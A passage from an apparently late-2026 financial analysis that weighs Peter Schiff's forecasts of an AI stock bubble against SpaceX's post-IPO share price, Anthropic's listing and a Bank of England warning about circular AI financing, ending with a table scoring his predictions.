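| Market value | About $1.8tn | About $2.2tn |
| Third-quarter revenue | $14.6bn | $16.8bn |
| Market value divided by annualised revenue | 31 | 32 |
| Operating margin | 19% | 11% (adjusted) |

In July, the critics had treated SpaceX's price as an oddity created by Musk's fans and by how few of its shares were available to trade. By December, investors were paying almost the same price for a dollar of revenue at SpaceX as at the AI developer that many of those critics thought was beating it.

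This can support either side. If Anthropic is fairly priced, SpaceX's price looks less strange. But Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares, much as SpaceX had, so its price in the first weeks calls for the same caution as SpaceX's in June. A share price that falls below the IPO price and then rises to 45% above it within a fortnight isn't a precise estimate of a company's value.

Anthropic's listing is hard to reconcile with Schiff's claim about timing, whichever view is right. Companies usually struggle to sell new shares after a bubble bursts, but Anthropic sold $81 billion of them five months after the supposed peak.

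### The Bank of England on AI borrowing

A few days later the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system. The largest cloud companies were on course to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026). The Bank described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures after recent falls and depended on AI delivering the profits investors expected.

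Financing is circular when AI companies fund one another's purchases, so that money invested in one becomes revenue at another. SpaceX is exposed to this because Anthropic may be providing a quarter of SpaceX's revenue, and Anthropic will spend some of the $81 billion it has just raised on computing. If investors lost interest in Anthropic, SpaceX's revenue could fall even if SpaceX had done nothing wrong.

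In the third quarter, however, Anthropic could have paid its rent with money from customers alone, without any from investors. The full-rate bill from SpaceX equals about 22% of Anthropic's revenue that quarter, and Anthropic made an adjusted operating profit. The worry applies more to the future, because SpaceX is borrowing and building on the assumption that tenants like Anthropic will keep growing.

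Like Schiff, the Bank warned that prices depended on profits that hadn't arrived yet. But the Bank described a risk that was still growing in November, while Schiff had said in July that the damage had probably already begun.

### How Schiff's forecasts turned out

By November Schiff was talking more about the American economy than about AI shares. In a post carried by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026), he wrote that AI capital spending was the only reason the economy was still growing, and that without it the United States would already be in recession. He expected a recession to lead to looser monetary policy, which would be bad for bonds and good for gold. On his podcast he said the economy was in the "final stages" of a collapse and the Federal Reserve had lost its war on inflation, according to Stocktwits' *Peter Schiff Warns 'Final Stages' Of Economic Collapse Are Here*.

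If AI spending was holding up the whole economy in November, as Schiff wrote in the post, the investment boom had continued for five months after the SpaceX IPO. He made no such concession in his July posts. He could hold both views, since share prices can fall before spending does, but the record in October makes that difficult.

| Schiff's forecast | When | Outcome by 4 December |
|---|---|---|
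| Most AI stocks "will go to zero" | May | Nothing close to it, though he set no deadline |
| A slowing AI boom would help pull down the stock market | 13 July | Untested, because AI spending kept rising |
| The AI bubble had "likely already popped" | 20 July | Wrong about the largest AI companies, which helped lift the S&P 500 to a record in October |
| SpaceX's chart did not look good | 20 July | Right at first: the shares fell another 10% by the end of the month |
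| The SpaceX IPO marked the peak of the AI bubble | 28 July | Right about SpaceX's own shares, wrong about Nvidia and the wider market |
| Overhyped shares had a "lot more air" to lose | 28 July | Wrong about SpaceX, which was about 22% higher |

An investor who sold SpaceX short at about $120 on the evening of 20 July would have been down 10% by 4 December, before the cost of borrowing the shares. One who waited until Schiff's post of 28 July, when the price was near $108, would have been down 22%. Either could have made money by closing the bet at the right moment in early August, but Schiff gave no guidance in his posts about when to do that.

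Schiff could still be right about value despite strong revenue since July, because Cisco's sales kept growing fast for nine months after its shares peaked. For SpaceX, nine months after the peak is mid-March 2027, in the quarter for which Johnsen has forecast $33–37 billion.
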